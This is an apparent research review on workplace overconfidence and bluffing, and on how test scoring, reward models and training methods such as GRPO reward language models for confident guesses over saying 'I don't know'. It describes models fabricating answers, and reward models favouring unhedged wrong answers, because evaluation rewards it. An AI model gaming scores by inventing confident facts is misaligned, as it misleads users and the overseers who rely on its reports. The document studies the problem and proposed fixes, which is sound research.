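Teams whose managers had volunteered scored 0.125 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would come up by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). The p-value stayed near 0.10 when Weidmann and colleagues adjusted for traits such as intelligence and appetite for risk. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because they randomized 39 sessions but calculated their margins of error as if the 728 teams were independent. The published version, *How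 do you identify a good manager?* (2026), again concludes that volunteers do worse. The safer conclusion from the earlier data is that wanting the job did not predict being good at it.

Weidmann and colleagues tentatively attribute this to overconfidence. After the last round, the managers compared their own performance with their peers', and those who had wanted to be in charge overrated themselves by 0.41 standard deviations more than the others. The volunteers who thought they were best with people also tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. But the researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they call the evidence suggestive.

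Using LinkedIn data, Weidmann and colleagues (2025) also found that people who managed well in the laboratory were substantially more likely to be promoted in their real careers. Organizations evidently reward skill, even if they also reward confidence.

The table shows how close each study comes to a decision about someone's career.

| Study | What people overrated | Outcome | Closeness to a real decision |
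|---|---|---|---|
| Ronay and colleagues, assessment center | The accuracy of their answers | Consultants' competency scores | Real applicants and assessors, but no record of who got the job |
| Ronay and colleagues, job talks | The accuracy of their answers | Marks from two research assistants | Students applying for an imaginary job |
| Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure | Their own ability, while growing up | Having a top job at 42 | Real jobs, but no record of how people got them |
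| Weidmann and colleagues | Their performance compared with their peers' | Team scores | A manager's role that lasted about two hours |

### A contest in which nobody is fooled

Overconfident people can win promotions even when the boss knows exactly how overconfident they are. *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model of two workers who compete for one promotion.

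The workers, Carl and Dana, each have an ability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and at the start neither they nor the firm knows what it is. Dana correctly expects hers to be 0.5 on average. Carl thinks he comes from a more gifted population and, in Bastani and colleagues' example, expects his to be about 0.67. Everyone else knows that Carl is overconfident, and he knows they think so but disagrees.

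In their first job, each produces

output = c + d × effort × ability,

where c and d are fixed positive numbers. Effort multiplies ability, so an extra hour of work achieves more if the worker is able. Carl thinks he is very able, so he expects more from the extra hour than Dana does, and he works harder. This discourages Dana slightly, because it lowers her chances.

The firm sees what each of them produced. It also correctly anticipates how hard each of them works, so it can work backward from output to ability and isn't misled by Carl's opinion of himself. But effort has a second effect, which is that people learn by working. The firm wants the person who will be more productive in the senior job, and therefore compares

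ability + q × effort

for the two of them, where q measures how much people learn from effort. Carl's extra effort gives him a small head start, equal to q times the difference in effort. In the example, q is 2 and the efforts are 0.324 and 0.308, so the head start is 0.032. Carl wins unless Dana's ability beats his by more than that. With abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, his chance is

1 − (1 − 0.032)² / 2,

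or about 53%. Carl himself would put it at 70%.

Carl has learned more on the job, so Dana needs more natural talent than he does to win the promotion. A promoted Dana therefore has a higher expected ability than a promoted Carl, 0.677 against 0.656. The firm chose correctly each time, given what Carl had learned, but someone comparing only the natural talent of promoted people might conclude that it favored overconfident men.

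Carl's advantage depends on the assumptions. If people learn less from effort, with q at 0.5, his chance falls to 51%, and the extra work his overconfidence leads him to do leaves him worse off than if neither worker had been overconfident. If effort and ability add up instead of multiplying, he works no harder than Dana and has no advantage. Bastani and colleagues consider multiplication the more typical case.

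Bluffing would not help Carl in this model. If he told everyone he was brilliant but privately expected an ability of 0.5, like Dana, he would work exactly as hard as she does and have an even chance. Overconfidence helps him only if it is sincere, because then it makes him work harder.

Promotion contests can also favor overconfident managers because they take more risk. Goel and Thakor (2008), whose model Ronay and colleagues summarize, describe managers who compete to be chief executive by choosing projects. Overconfident managers trust their private information too much and underestimate their projects' risk, so they get more extreme results. Suppose four managers choose projects that return 5%, and a fifth chooses one that is equally likely to gain or lose 20%. His project earns nothing on average, but if the firm sees every result accurately and promotes whoever did best, he wins half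 the time, compared with one time in five if it drew lots. A manager who understood the odds and took the same gamble on purpose would be just as likely to be promoted as one who was sincerely overconfident.

Goel and Thakor found that moderate overconfidence in managers is good for a company, because cautious managers invest too little. Greater overconfidence leads to too much investment and reduces the company's value.

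### Managers who remember their results too kindly

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 store managers at a food and drink chain. The managers had an unusually good chance to become more realistic about their performance by seeing their results over a few years. Every quarter, the company ranked them all on profits, sales growth, a secret shopper's rating and a regional manager's evaluation, and sent each of them the complete ranking. A typical bonus was worth about 22% of base salary, so the managers had good reason to read it.

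The researchers asked managers to predict their rank in the coming quarter. Judged by their past results, 48% were too optimistic and 21% too pessimistic. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the others, although they had seen many more rankings.

The managers also had to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, about two months after receiving the results. Those who had done best remembered it accurately. The others made substantial mistakes, mostly in their own favor, and the managers with the most flattering memories were particularly likely to make overconfident predictions. The flattering memories may cause the overconfidence, or a wish to think well of oneself may cause both. Huffman and colleagues don't claim to separate these possibilities, but either would explain how people can receive regular feedback for years without becoming realistic. Showing the analyst how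 often she has been wrong might therefore help less than one would hope, at least if she has to remember it.

The overconfident managers performed no worse than their colleagues, though they hired fewer assistant managers and gave their employees less freedom to make decisions. They stayed overconfident despite the company's records, but their inflated predictions earned them nothing because bonuses depended on their recorded rankings.

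Most companies have no quarterly league table, so people may judge themselves against their colleagues instead. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, found that overconfidence spreads this way. When they randomly paired people to work together, partners became more alike in how much they overrated their own performance. In further experiments, just observing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident. The effect lasted for days, carried over to other kinds of tasks and reached people who had never met the original overconfident person. But people caught it only from members of their own group. Different teams or companies could therefore come to see different levels of confidence as normal, and a newcomer might become overconfident without anyone rewarding her for it.

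### When people know they are making it up

The evidence so far concerns sincere overconfidence, or at least behavior that doesn't require pretending. The evidence on people who knowingly invent things is more limited and mostly self-reported.

Sincere overconfidence can turn into invention. Schrand and Zechman (2012), whose work Ronay and colleagues recount, examined 49 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as misstating their accounts. About a quarter had committed outright fraud. At the others, executives appear to have started with an honest overestimate and then felt forced to keep misreporting to hide it. An analyst who half-remembered the 82% could end up in the same position if her manager asked for next year's figure too. The sample includes only companies that were caught, so it can't show how often people benefit from such misreporting.

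The most direct evidence that bluffing sometimes helps people get hired comes from job interviews. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, asked undergraduates who were looking for jobs what they had done in interviews. Over 90% reported some kind of faking. For the kinds closest to lying, such as making up experience, the share ranged from 28% to 75%. Those who faked were more likely to get a second interview or an offer. Faking may have helped them, or very keen candidates may both prepare better and exaggerate more. Interviewers seem to have trouble noticing faking. Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2015), in *Honest and Deceptive Impression Management in the Employment Interview*, found that interviewers' impressions of which tactics applicants were using didn't match the applicants' own reports.

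In a survey published by Use.ai, an AI vendor, 37% of 10,417 workers admitted to pretending to know something. Use.ai may benefit from the impression that workers are short of answers, and respondents may have forgotten bluffing or been reluctant to admit it. "Pretending to know something" can also mean anything from nodding at an unfamiliar acronym to inventing a renewal rate. Even if the 37% is accurate, it measures only how common pretending is, not whether the pretenders got ahead.

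Shane Littrell, a psychologist at Cornell University, has studied how audiences respond to empty corporate language. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*, describes his four studies of 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada. Participants read corporate statements and rated how much "business savvy" each one showed. Some were real quotations from business leaders. An algorithm assembled the others from buzzwords, so they sounded plausible but meant almost nothing. Littrell used the ratings to build a scale of how easily such language impresses people.

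The people most impressed by corporate bullshit did worse on tests of analytic thinking and on exercises in choosing the best response to a problem at work. They were also more likely to see their supervisors as charismatic and to use exaggerated or misleading language to impress others. If people like this decide on promotions, they might pick others who talk the same way, but Littrell didn't test that. He thinks that falling for corporate bullshit can hold back an employee's career.

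His statements also differ from the analyst's answer. Littrell told Fortune (2026) that corporate bullshit is meant to sound smart but fails to be accurate, meaningful or helpful. The analyst's "82% renewed" is meaningful, and would be useful if true. A person who sees through "customer differentiated value proposition" might still accept an invented percentage, because its wording doesn't show that it was made up.

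In *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale* (2020), Littrell and his colleagues point out that psychologists had mostly studied who falls for bullshit and had largely overlooked why people produce it. Their scale separates bullshitting to impress others from bullshitting to avoid a direct answer. The analyst's "82%" may make her look well informed or just let her avoid an awkward question. A manager who wanted her to stop would need to know that she had made the figure up and which motive she had.

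### Where confidence is useful, and where calibration pays

Some of overconfident people's advantage may be deserved. Ronay and colleagues cite a study of 290 companies by Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in which hiring an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25–35% rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. But they also cite Malmendier and Tate (2008), who studied 394 large US firms and found that overconfident chief executives were 65% more likely to make decisions that destroyed value. A company that needs inventions might reasonably take that risk. A bank probably shouldn't, since in the years before a crisis, overconfident bank executives were more likely to lower lending standards and borrow more, and their banks then had more defaults.

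Confidence can also help make a prediction come true. If a project leader says "we'll finish by June" and her team believes her, they may work harder and meet the date. But confidence can't change a fact about the past, such as how many Portuguese customers renewed last year. An organization could have good reasons to promote people who are confident about what they will do, and still be harmed by rewarding the same tone in people who are reporting facts. Assessors who score a candidate's general air of leadership can't easily distinguish these two kinds of confidence.

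People in some jobs do learn to match their confidence to the facts, and weather forecasters are the classic example. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that it rained about as often as American forecasters had said it would. Forecasters state a number, learn the outcome within a day or so, and repeat this with similar questions hundreds of times a year. Anyone can keep a record of their accuracy. Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, similarly found that expert bridge players were close to perfectly calibrated about whether they would make their contracts, while amateurs were overconfident.

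Quick results don't always correct overconfidence. Huffman and colleagues note that truck drivers and professional poker players show signs of it, even though they constantly see evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Poker players may find it easy to blame the cards, because one evening's winnings are weak evidence of skill and they don't have to write down a probability before each hand.

What the audience rewards also matters. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver describes how the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, used to overstate small chances of rain. When the channel forecast a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers blame the forecaster for unexpected rain, but few complain about an unexpectedly dry day. The forecasts were easy to check, and checking them did reveal the bias, but the broadcaster had to please viewers, who weren't tracking its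 accuracy.

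## When a guess pays better than admitting ignorance

Like the Weather Channel, the analyst with the Portuguese question has an audience to please. Her gain from saying "82%" depends on how her manager treats right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, and on how often anyone finds out which answers were right. The same factors determine what a model gains by guessing when its answers are scored in training.

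### What a guess is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right and *v* the verification rate. A confident answer that nobody checks earns *a*. A checked answer earns *R* if it proves right and costs *L* if it proves wrong. Admitting ignorance earns *h*. On average, a guess pays

(1 − *v*)*a* + *v*[*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*]

and it beats admitting ignorance whenever this comes to more than *h*.

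Suppose an analyst scores 1 point for a firm answer that proves right or that nobody checks, loses 4 points for one that is proven wrong, and scores 0.3 for admitting ignorance. Her hunch has a 40% chance of being right, so if someone checks it, her expected score is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4, or −2. If the chance of a check is *v*, her expected score for guessing is 1 − 3*v*. When her manager checks one figure in ten, that is 0.7, more than twice the score for admitting ignorance. When he checks three in ten, it is 0.1, and she does better to admit that she doesn't know. Inventing a figure has the higher expected score whenever *v* is below about 0.23, even though the figure is probably wrong and an error loses four times as many points as a right answer earns.

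If a proven error loses only 1 point, a guess earns 1 − 1.2*v* on average, and admitting ignorance becomes the better choice only when *v* exceeds about 0.58. A manager who can't check more often can therefore discourage guessing by penalizing proven errors more heavily or rewarding admissions of ignorance more. With *L* back at 4, doubling *h* to 0.6 lowers the share of answers that must be checked from 23% to 13%.

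| Symbol | In an office | In a training run |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the analyst's hunch is right | Chance that the model's answer is right |
| *v* | Share of figures that someone compares with the records | Share of answers that a rater or a program checks |
| *a* | Credit for a prompt, firm answer that nobody checks | Score for a confident answer that nobody checks |
| *R* | Credit for a figure that proves right | Score for an answer that passes a check |
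| *L* | Lost trust, a lost bonus or a reprimand | Points deducted for a proven error |
| *h* | Credit for "I don't have that figure" | Score for abstaining |

Most of these are hard to set in an office. A firm can raise *v* by auditing a sample of answers, but managers tend to check figures that look odd, so a guesser can avoid a check by picking an ordinary one. With Spain at 80%, a guess of 82% won't look odd. *L* may also be smaller than managers think, since in experiments by Kennedy and colleagues, overconfident people had no lower status than accurate ones after their scores were revealed. In a training run, *v* can be close to 1 for mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers, and close to 0 for questions like the manager's.

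The formula describes a bluffer, who knows how weak her hunch is. An analyst who believes she is 90% likely to be right expects a checked answer to earn 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5 points. That is more than the 0.3 for admitting ignorance, so she would say "82%" even if the manager checked every figure. The formula also leaves out the option of finding out the answer first, and the fact that some people won't make up numbers whatever the reward.

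### Checking the answer or checking the question

The example assumed a 4-point penalty for a proven error, but a boss may have little reason to be that harsh.

Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, use game theory to work out when experts who care about their reputation will admit ignorance. An earlier version (Backus and Little, 2018) has more about workplaces. It quotes the economist Steven Levitt, who could count on one hand the times he had heard someone in a company say "I don't know" in front of the boss, to a question the boss might have expected them to answer. It also quotes Daryl Morey, who later ran basketball teams, on his interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The firm told him he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. He said that was because he wasn't certain, and the firm replied that he had to be, given the prices clients were paying.

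In the model, experts are either competent or incompetent, and questions are either answerable or unanswerable. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns neither. A question is unanswerable if nobody could work out the answer from the available evidence, so the question about the Portuguese renewal rate counts as unanswerable even though a true figure exists.

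Backus and Little imagine a regulator who asks an expert whether a chemical is harmful. The regulator decides best if experts who don't know say so, because she can then choose a moderate rule. If the chemical is equally likely to be harmful or safe, a moderate rule scores 0.75 in their formula, where 1 is a perfect decision. A strict or lax rule based on a guess scores 0.5 on average.

A hypothetical example shows why experts guess anyway. Suppose 18 of 30 experts are competent and a third of the questions they are asked are answerable. Six experts will know the answer to their question. Of the 24 who don't, 12 are competent but were asked an unanswerable question. If everyone is honest, the regulator should therefore think that an expert who says "I don't know" has a 50% chance of being competent, down from 60% before he spoke. An expert who gives the right answer must be competent.

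Now suppose the regulator later finds out whether the chemical is harmful. An expert who doesn't know has an even chance of guessing correctly. If he is right, she is sure he is competent. If he is wrong, she learns that he didn't know, but half of the experts who didn't know are competent, so her estimate of the chance that he is competent should still be 50%. Her estimate therefore averages 75% if he guesses, compared with 50% if he admits he doesn't know.

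A wrong guess gives the expert the same payoff as admitting ignorance, so guessing has a higher expected payoff for any *p* above zero, even when the regulator checks every answer. A fair judgment of competence can't produce a 4-point penalty. That would have to come from something else, such as a lost bonus or a rule against inventing figures.

Backus and Little find that checking whether the question was answerable helps more. A competent expert with an unanswerable question can then safely say he doesn't know. The regulator learns that nobody could have known, so her confidence in him stays at 60%. If he had given an answer, she would know he had made it up.

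The incompetent expert can't tell which kind of question he has. If he says "I don't know," the question turns out to be unanswerable two times in three, and she still gives him 60%. The third time, she realizes that a competent expert would have known. That averages 40%. If he guesses, he passes for competent one time in three and gives himself away the other two, which averages 33%. So he admits ignorance too, if only because it is safer. (These sums assume that experts care at least slightly about the regulator's decision. Otherwise, those who know the answer would have no reason to report it correctly.)

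The incompetent expert's honesty still depends on how many questions are answerable. If half were, the expert would average 30% by admitting ignorance and 50% by guessing, and would start guessing again. Backus and Little conclude more generally that experts have more reason to guess when questions usually have answers, and less when most experts are competent.

Such a check can be easy. In the Portuguese case, the manager only needs to ask whoever runs the customer database whether the company tracks renewals by country. This would expose the analyst's "82%" as a guess even if it happened to be right, whereas comparing it with the true rate would expose it only if it were wrong. Managers often don't know enough to judge whether a question was answerable, and the 2018 version by Backus and Little suggests having experts manage other experts.

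The pessimistic half of the result depends on a debatable assumption about how the regulator treats a wrong guess. Standard game theory would allow her to take it as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little rule this out because competent and incompetent experts who don't know the answer have the same reasons to guess, so she can't infer from an error which kind she has hired. Real observers may draw that inference anyway. The readers in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues preferred the cautious candidate once they saw the scores, though both candidates had done equally badly. If the regulator treated every error as proof of incompetence, the guess in the example would average 50%, no better than honesty, and a guess with worse odds would do worse than honesty. Checking answers may therefore work better in offices than in the model, because people judge errors less fairly than they should.

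The model also covers one answer to one question, whereas an analyst builds up a record over years. It shows mathematically that the incentive to guess can survive perfect fact-checking, but it doesn't measure how often real experts act on that incentive.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Developers constantly test their language models and compete over the results. In 2025, OpenAI examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked each answer only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

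Right-or-wrong marking sets *v* and *R* to 1 and *L* and *h* to 0 in the payoff formula. A guess then scores *p* on average, and admitting ignorance scores 0. Even a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being Adam Kalai's birthday, so a model will score higher on average by naming one than by abstaining. OpenAI gives a short proof that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know.

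OpenAI traces the gaps in a model's knowledge to pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate a huge body of text, rather than to the marking. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in those cases, but developers have little reason to do so when tests mark answers only as right or wrong.

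OpenAI proposes that tests announce a confidence threshold *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is worthwhile if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper has 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, on average, while one that is 70% likely scores −0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining score the same on average.

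| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Average score for answering at *p* = 0.8 | Average score for answering at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −5.0 |

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams also penalize errors, as the American SAT used to. Partial credit for blank answers discourages guessing too. If a blank earns 0.75 and errors lose no points, answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above 0.75, as before. Test-takers usually know the marking scheme, and OpenAI wants it disclosed to models too. If the penalty is secret, a model that guesses often will score higher under some penalties and one that guesses rarely under others, so their ranking depends partly on luck.

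The proof shows how to score well on a test, but not how closely developers train their models to fit such tests or how much fabrication would disappear if the tests changed. Some models already abstain more than right-or-wrong marking would justify. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, became more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence fell below about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. A good test-taker would do the same if a wrong answer lost a little over three times as many points as a right answer earned. So OpenAI goes too far in saying that models are always in "test-taking" mode.

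Sorting every response into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves no category for an answer like "Perhaps around 80%, going by Spain," which may be the most useful thing the analyst could say. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling the three categories a false trichotomy but still better than two.

A bigger problem for workplaces is that the penalty rule assumes someone marks every answer. Suppose a manager checks only a fifth of them, and gives a full point for each confident answer he doesn't check. To keep the threshold at 75%, he would have to raise the penalty for a proven error from 3 points to 19. Few managers would punish one wrong figure that severely, and if they did, people would probably stop answering their questions or hide their mistakes.

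### Whether a model responds to the same incentive

Unlike the regulator in the game, developers can deduct points for an error without believing that it proves incompetence, because the penalty *L* is a number they can set in a program, for example to 4 or 19.

An employee can change her answers as soon as she reads a new rule, but training changes a model by making its higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty therefore has no effect unless it changes how the model's own answers score relative to one another. If a model gives eight confident wrong answers to a question, all eight get the same score, and a training method that only compares them can't favor any of them. The model would have to say "I don't know" at least occasionally before training could reward it for doing so.

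He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a training method's calculations can also cancel the effect of a penalty. Wu and colleagues had earlier trained a model with the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty and stated the threshold in each question, but the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold. They used GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before reinforcing them, GRPO divides each answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

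Suppose a model answers one question eight times, with two wrong answers and six abstentions, which score 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average score is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong answer is 1.73 standard deviations below average. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −2.25 and the standard deviation is 3.90, so each wrong answer is still 1.73 standard deviations below average. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Only groups of answers that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of that difference, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

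They dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties during training so they wouldn't outweigh everything else. When they then raised the stated threshold from 10% to 90%, a small model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that a model can respond to the penalty for an error much as the formula predicts, provided the training method preserves that penalty.

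It isn't evidence that the model can detect when it is guessing. At the 90% threshold, the model was right only 81% of the time. It did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, where its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold. A larger model did hardly better. The test uses the kind of questions on which models are most likely to invent answers, and the first model got fewer than 5% of them right when it had to answer them all.

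In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also distinguish having a reason to abstain from knowing when to. They used an equivalent scoring rule that multiplies every score by 1 − *t*, so at a threshold of 85% a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. Reinforcement learning with this rule brought no consistent improvement, though they had a small budget and trained on only 504 questions.

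On one set of trivia questions, a separate component trained to judge the model's answers and withhold doubtful ones worked better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. It let through 30.9% of answers instead of 20.2%, and the error rate among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, which Terven and colleagues hadn't used to train or adjust the system, it would have scored higher by never answering. A penalty for wrong answers gives a model good reason to keep quiet when it is unsure, but a model that misjudges its own chances isn't unsure at the right times. An analyst who sincerely thinks her hunch is 90% certain has the same problem.

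All these experiments used questions with known answers, and the researchers chose the scores themselves. When the score comes from a reward model, *L* and *h* instead depend on how raters responded to a wrong answer or an honest "I don't know."

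## How raters and reward models treat expressions of doubt

Raters mark down answers that express doubt, but only slightly in the data researchers have examined. Reward models mark them down much more.

### A small gap in the labels

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public collections of preference data for hedges, such as "I think it's," and phrases of certainty, such as "I'm certain." They call a text a plain statement if it contains neither.

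In the data Zhou and colleagues analyzed, raters slightly disfavored expressions of doubt, but they didn't favor expressions of certainty over plain statements. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Phrases of certainty were also slightly rarer in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). In paired comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those expressing certainty. They chose plain texts 9% more often than those expressing certainty.

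The raters weren't workplace raters, such as employees judging answers to their own questions, so the gap can't show what AI would learn from workplace feedback. It may not even show that raters dislike doubt. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, answers with a phrase of certainty were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32% of the time. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who knew the facts would have rejected more of them regardless of wording.

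Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these collections. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" along with the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. If raters' 9% gap means that they preferred plain texts in about 54.5% of comparisons, the matching gap in scores would be only 0.18 points.

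This comparison exaggerates how much the reward model amplified its raters' preferences. The texts that raters compared differed in many ways besides the hedge, which diluted the hedge's effect, while the openings differed in almost nothing else. Part of the jump from 0.18 to 5.89 would therefore appear even if the reward model had matched those preferences exactly.

### What readers do with a plain statement

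Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements about as much as on expressions of certainty, so raters' indifference to boasting isn't reassuring. The researchers showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and the first words of an answer from an AI called Marvin. Each person decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it answered plainly. When it hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

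Readers probably trust an assistant that writes "82% renewed" about as much as one that writes "I'm certain that 82% renewed." So raters who mildly prefer plain statements to ones that express certainty or doubt are still favoring answers that readers take as confident.

In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin was certain only when right and hedged only when wrong, people made the correct decision 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then behaved as it had with the first group. The second group made the correct decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. For a third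 group, Marvin instead hedged on five right answers in the early rounds. This group made the correct decision in 66% of those rounds but recovered to 98% in the later ones.

Too much confidence therefore did more lasting damage than too much doubt. After Marvin's confident errors, people also relied more often on its hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the difference between the groups.

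### The same answer with a different number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models the same answer twice with different confidence scores attached. This separates the wording of an answer from its quality, which counting hedges in previously labeled answers can't do. They used RewardBench, a test that provides a better and a worse answer to every prompt. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer and told the reward model what the scale meant. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3.

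The reward models consistently rated both better and worse answers higher when they came with a high confidence score, which is reasonable only for the better ones. When Leng and colleagues attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse, without changing the answers themselves, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without any scores.

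Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first retrains the reward model.

1. They take a pair from the preference data and make four texts from it: the chosen answer with a high number and with a low one, and the rejected answer with a high number and with a low one.
2. They continue training a finished reward model, so that the chosen answer scores higher with the high number and the rejected answer scores higher with the low number.
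3. They train the language model against this reward model, and ask it to state its confidence in some of the prompts.

In the second step, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rejected answer scores two points higher with the low number, the second term adds only 0.13 to the loss. If it scores two points higher with the high number, the term adds 2.13, so training pushes hard against that mistake.

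The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. Leng and colleagues first delete the stated confidence from the answer and let the reward model score what is left. Then they compute

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. For example, if the average is 1, an answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 at 90% stated confidence and 1.4 at 10%, while an answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

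The table shows results for Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy within groups of answers given with similar confidence.

| Test | Error, ordinary RLHF | Error, first repair | Error, second repair | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
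| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 76%, 77%, 77% |
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 91%, 90%, 91% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 47%, 47%, 45% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 11%, 12%, 10% |

Both repairs reduced the error and hardly changed accuracy. The models did about as well as before on two tests of general helpfulness. But on the mathematics problems, the repaired models still assigned almost full confidence to answers that were wrong about nine times in ten.

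A model can also lower its calibration error by stating lower confidence in every answer, without learning which answers are doubtful. Leng and colleagues separately measured how often a right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. Across six tests, the figure for Llama3-8B ranged from 49% to 65% after ordinary RLHF, from 49% to 61% after the first repair and from 49% to 59% after the second. So this model mostly learned to state lower confidence in all its answers.

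They got better results with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO version of the first repair cut another small model's error on TruthfulQA from 29.1 to 10.4 points, though ordinary DPO on the same extra data cut it to 21.2. On the mathematics problems, when the model wrote out its reasoning, the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53% to 72%.

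Neither repair needs anyone to check whether answers are true, which Leng and colleagues present as an advantage. For the Portuguese question, this is a weakness. The first repair treats the answer raters chose as the one that deserves confidence. If they chose the invented "82%," it would train the reward model to score "82%, confidence 9" above "82%, confidence 2." The second repair would also favor high confidence in the invented figure if the reward model gave it an above-average score.

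### Deleting the penalty from a finished reward model

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still penalize expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a major ranking. They used questions with known answers from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is 42") and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

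They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers as follows:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

The reward models broke this order in two ways. First, they usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged, between 61% and 99% of the time depending on the model and the test. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher more often on one of the four tests. Second, they often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one. Hedging the right answer reduced the share of questions on which they picked it by 22.6 percentage points on average. On mathematics problems, the top-ranked model scored the hedged right answer higher only 26.5% of the time.

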